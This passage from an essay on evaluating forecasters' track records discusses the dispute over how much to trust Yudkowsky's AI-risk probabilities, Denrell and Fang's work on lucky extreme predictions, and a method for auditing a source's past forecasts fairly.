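Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from having trustworthy probabilities, which seems to be the main point of the dispute. Ngo would correct Yudkowsky's figures for overconfidence and then take his general outlook very seriously. Ngo thought a factor of two in someone's credence rarely changes a decision about funding research. Another participant replied that the gap can be far larger. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a difference in only one future in 10,000, whereas at 50% it makes a difference in half of them. Originality is a good reason to look into a danger someone has pointed out, but overconfidence matters when deciding how to divide money between two dangers, because that decision depends on their probabilities.

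Some readers disliked the whole exercise. One argued that Yudkowsky had set out his reasons at length, so critics should refute those instead of attacking his credibility. Garfinkel partly agreed, and said a community would probably be unhealthy if its most committed members spent more than about a fifth as much space on people's records as on arguments. But he said that if he had ten hours to form a view of nanotechnology, with no training in chemistry, he might do best to spend most of them finding out what various people believed and how much to trust each one. He is right, and this fits Yudkowsky's principle, because an argument makes its author irrelevant only for people who can assess it, which most people couldn't do for nanotechnology after ten hours.

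### Does one great success restore trust?

A person whose forecasts have mostly failed may still have one spectacular success. The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for predicting the recession of 2007 to 2009, although he had been predicting one for years. Lerch and colleagues list newspaper headlines from the time that celebrate such people, including "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so".

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a mathematical model of forecasting, then tested it in two laboratory experiments and on professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation published in the Wall Street Journal. Among the Journal's forecasters, the analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes, six, also had the worst overall accuracy. This analyst's forecasts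 missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts (Denrell 2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a California jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

The explanation is that some people overreact to whatever they have just noticed. They therefore predict extreme outcomes more often than careful people do, and correctly predict more of them. Suppose one quarter in twenty brings an extreme outcome. A careful forecaster predicts an extreme outcome in 20% of the quarters that bring one and 1% of those that don't. For a reckless forecaster, the figures are 50% and 40%. If the two types are equally common, someone who correctly predicts an extreme outcome is 71%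 likely to be reckless. Yet only about 6% of the reckless forecaster's predictions of extreme outcomes come true, compared with about half of the careful forecaster's.

The remedy is to check for failed predictions as well. If a forecaster called the one extreme quarter correctly and predicted nothing extreme in the other nineteen, she is more than 5,000 times as likely to be the careful type. Her correct call now counts heavily in her favour, though it would count against a forecaster whose other predictions were unknown. The loss of Challenger was such good evidence for NASA's engineers because they had given one estimate for every flight, so nobody could suspect them of having made and forgotten a hundred other predictions.

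A critic on the website Daily Speculations complained that the study's data covered only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that it counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% from the average prediction. According to him, forecasters' share of extreme forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with their average error, which he thought was bound to happen by chance. The correlation is partly built in, since anyone who makes wild forecasts in an ordinary quarter will miss by a wide margin, but that is also Denrell and Fang's point. The dates are a more serious problem, because those three years included no financial crisis. Someone who always expected one would have looked less foolish over a period that included 2008. The study also concerned interest rates and inflation, where everyone makes a forecast every time, whereas people who warn of catastrophes choose when to speak,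 which makes their successes even harder to interpret.

Public attention rewards reckless forecasters because, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out, nobody checks exaggerated forecasts when nothing happens. It is a mistake to remember only Ehrlich's failed forecasts, as his critics do, or only Roubini's successful one, as his admirers do.

### How to audit a record fairly

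An auditor should start by listing the source's predictions without regard to how they turned out, such as every forecast in certain books or in all the interviews the source gave between two dates. If there are too many to check, a random sample will do. A sample of fifty would give the failure rate to within about 14 percentage points, which is much better than any number of examples that a friend or an enemy remembers. The list should include warnings, reassurances, and dangers the source considered and dismissed.

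Before looking up any outcomes, the auditor should next decide what will count as success and by what date. Otherwise the auditor could choose dates that favour one side. With the metal prices, for example, starting in the 1980s would let Simon win and starting in the 1990s would let Ehrlich win. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened, so an auditor would take everything the source put at 10% and check whether about 10% of those events happened. It also helps to score other people who answered the same questions at the same time. In the 2008 debate, Hanson praised an AI project called Cyc that now looks like a dead end, so a reader who counted only Yudkowsky's errors would get a false idea of which man had the better judgement.

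Past predictions deserve more weight if the correlation, ρ, between their errors and the new warning's error is high. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is highly relevant to his AI forecasts because both depend on how fast he thinks a new technology will arrive and how little chance he gives people of controlling it. His views on physics or diet are much less relevant.

Finally, the auditor should allow for a change of method if there is evidence of one beyond the source's word. For example, outsiders can verify that a forecaster who used to rely on hunches now publishes probabilities with reasons, and the auditor can score the two periods separately. The allowance has to apply to successes too, so if the auditor excludes Yudkowsky's mistaken forecasts from before 2002 because he was young and thought differently, the auditor must also exclude his correct ones from those years.
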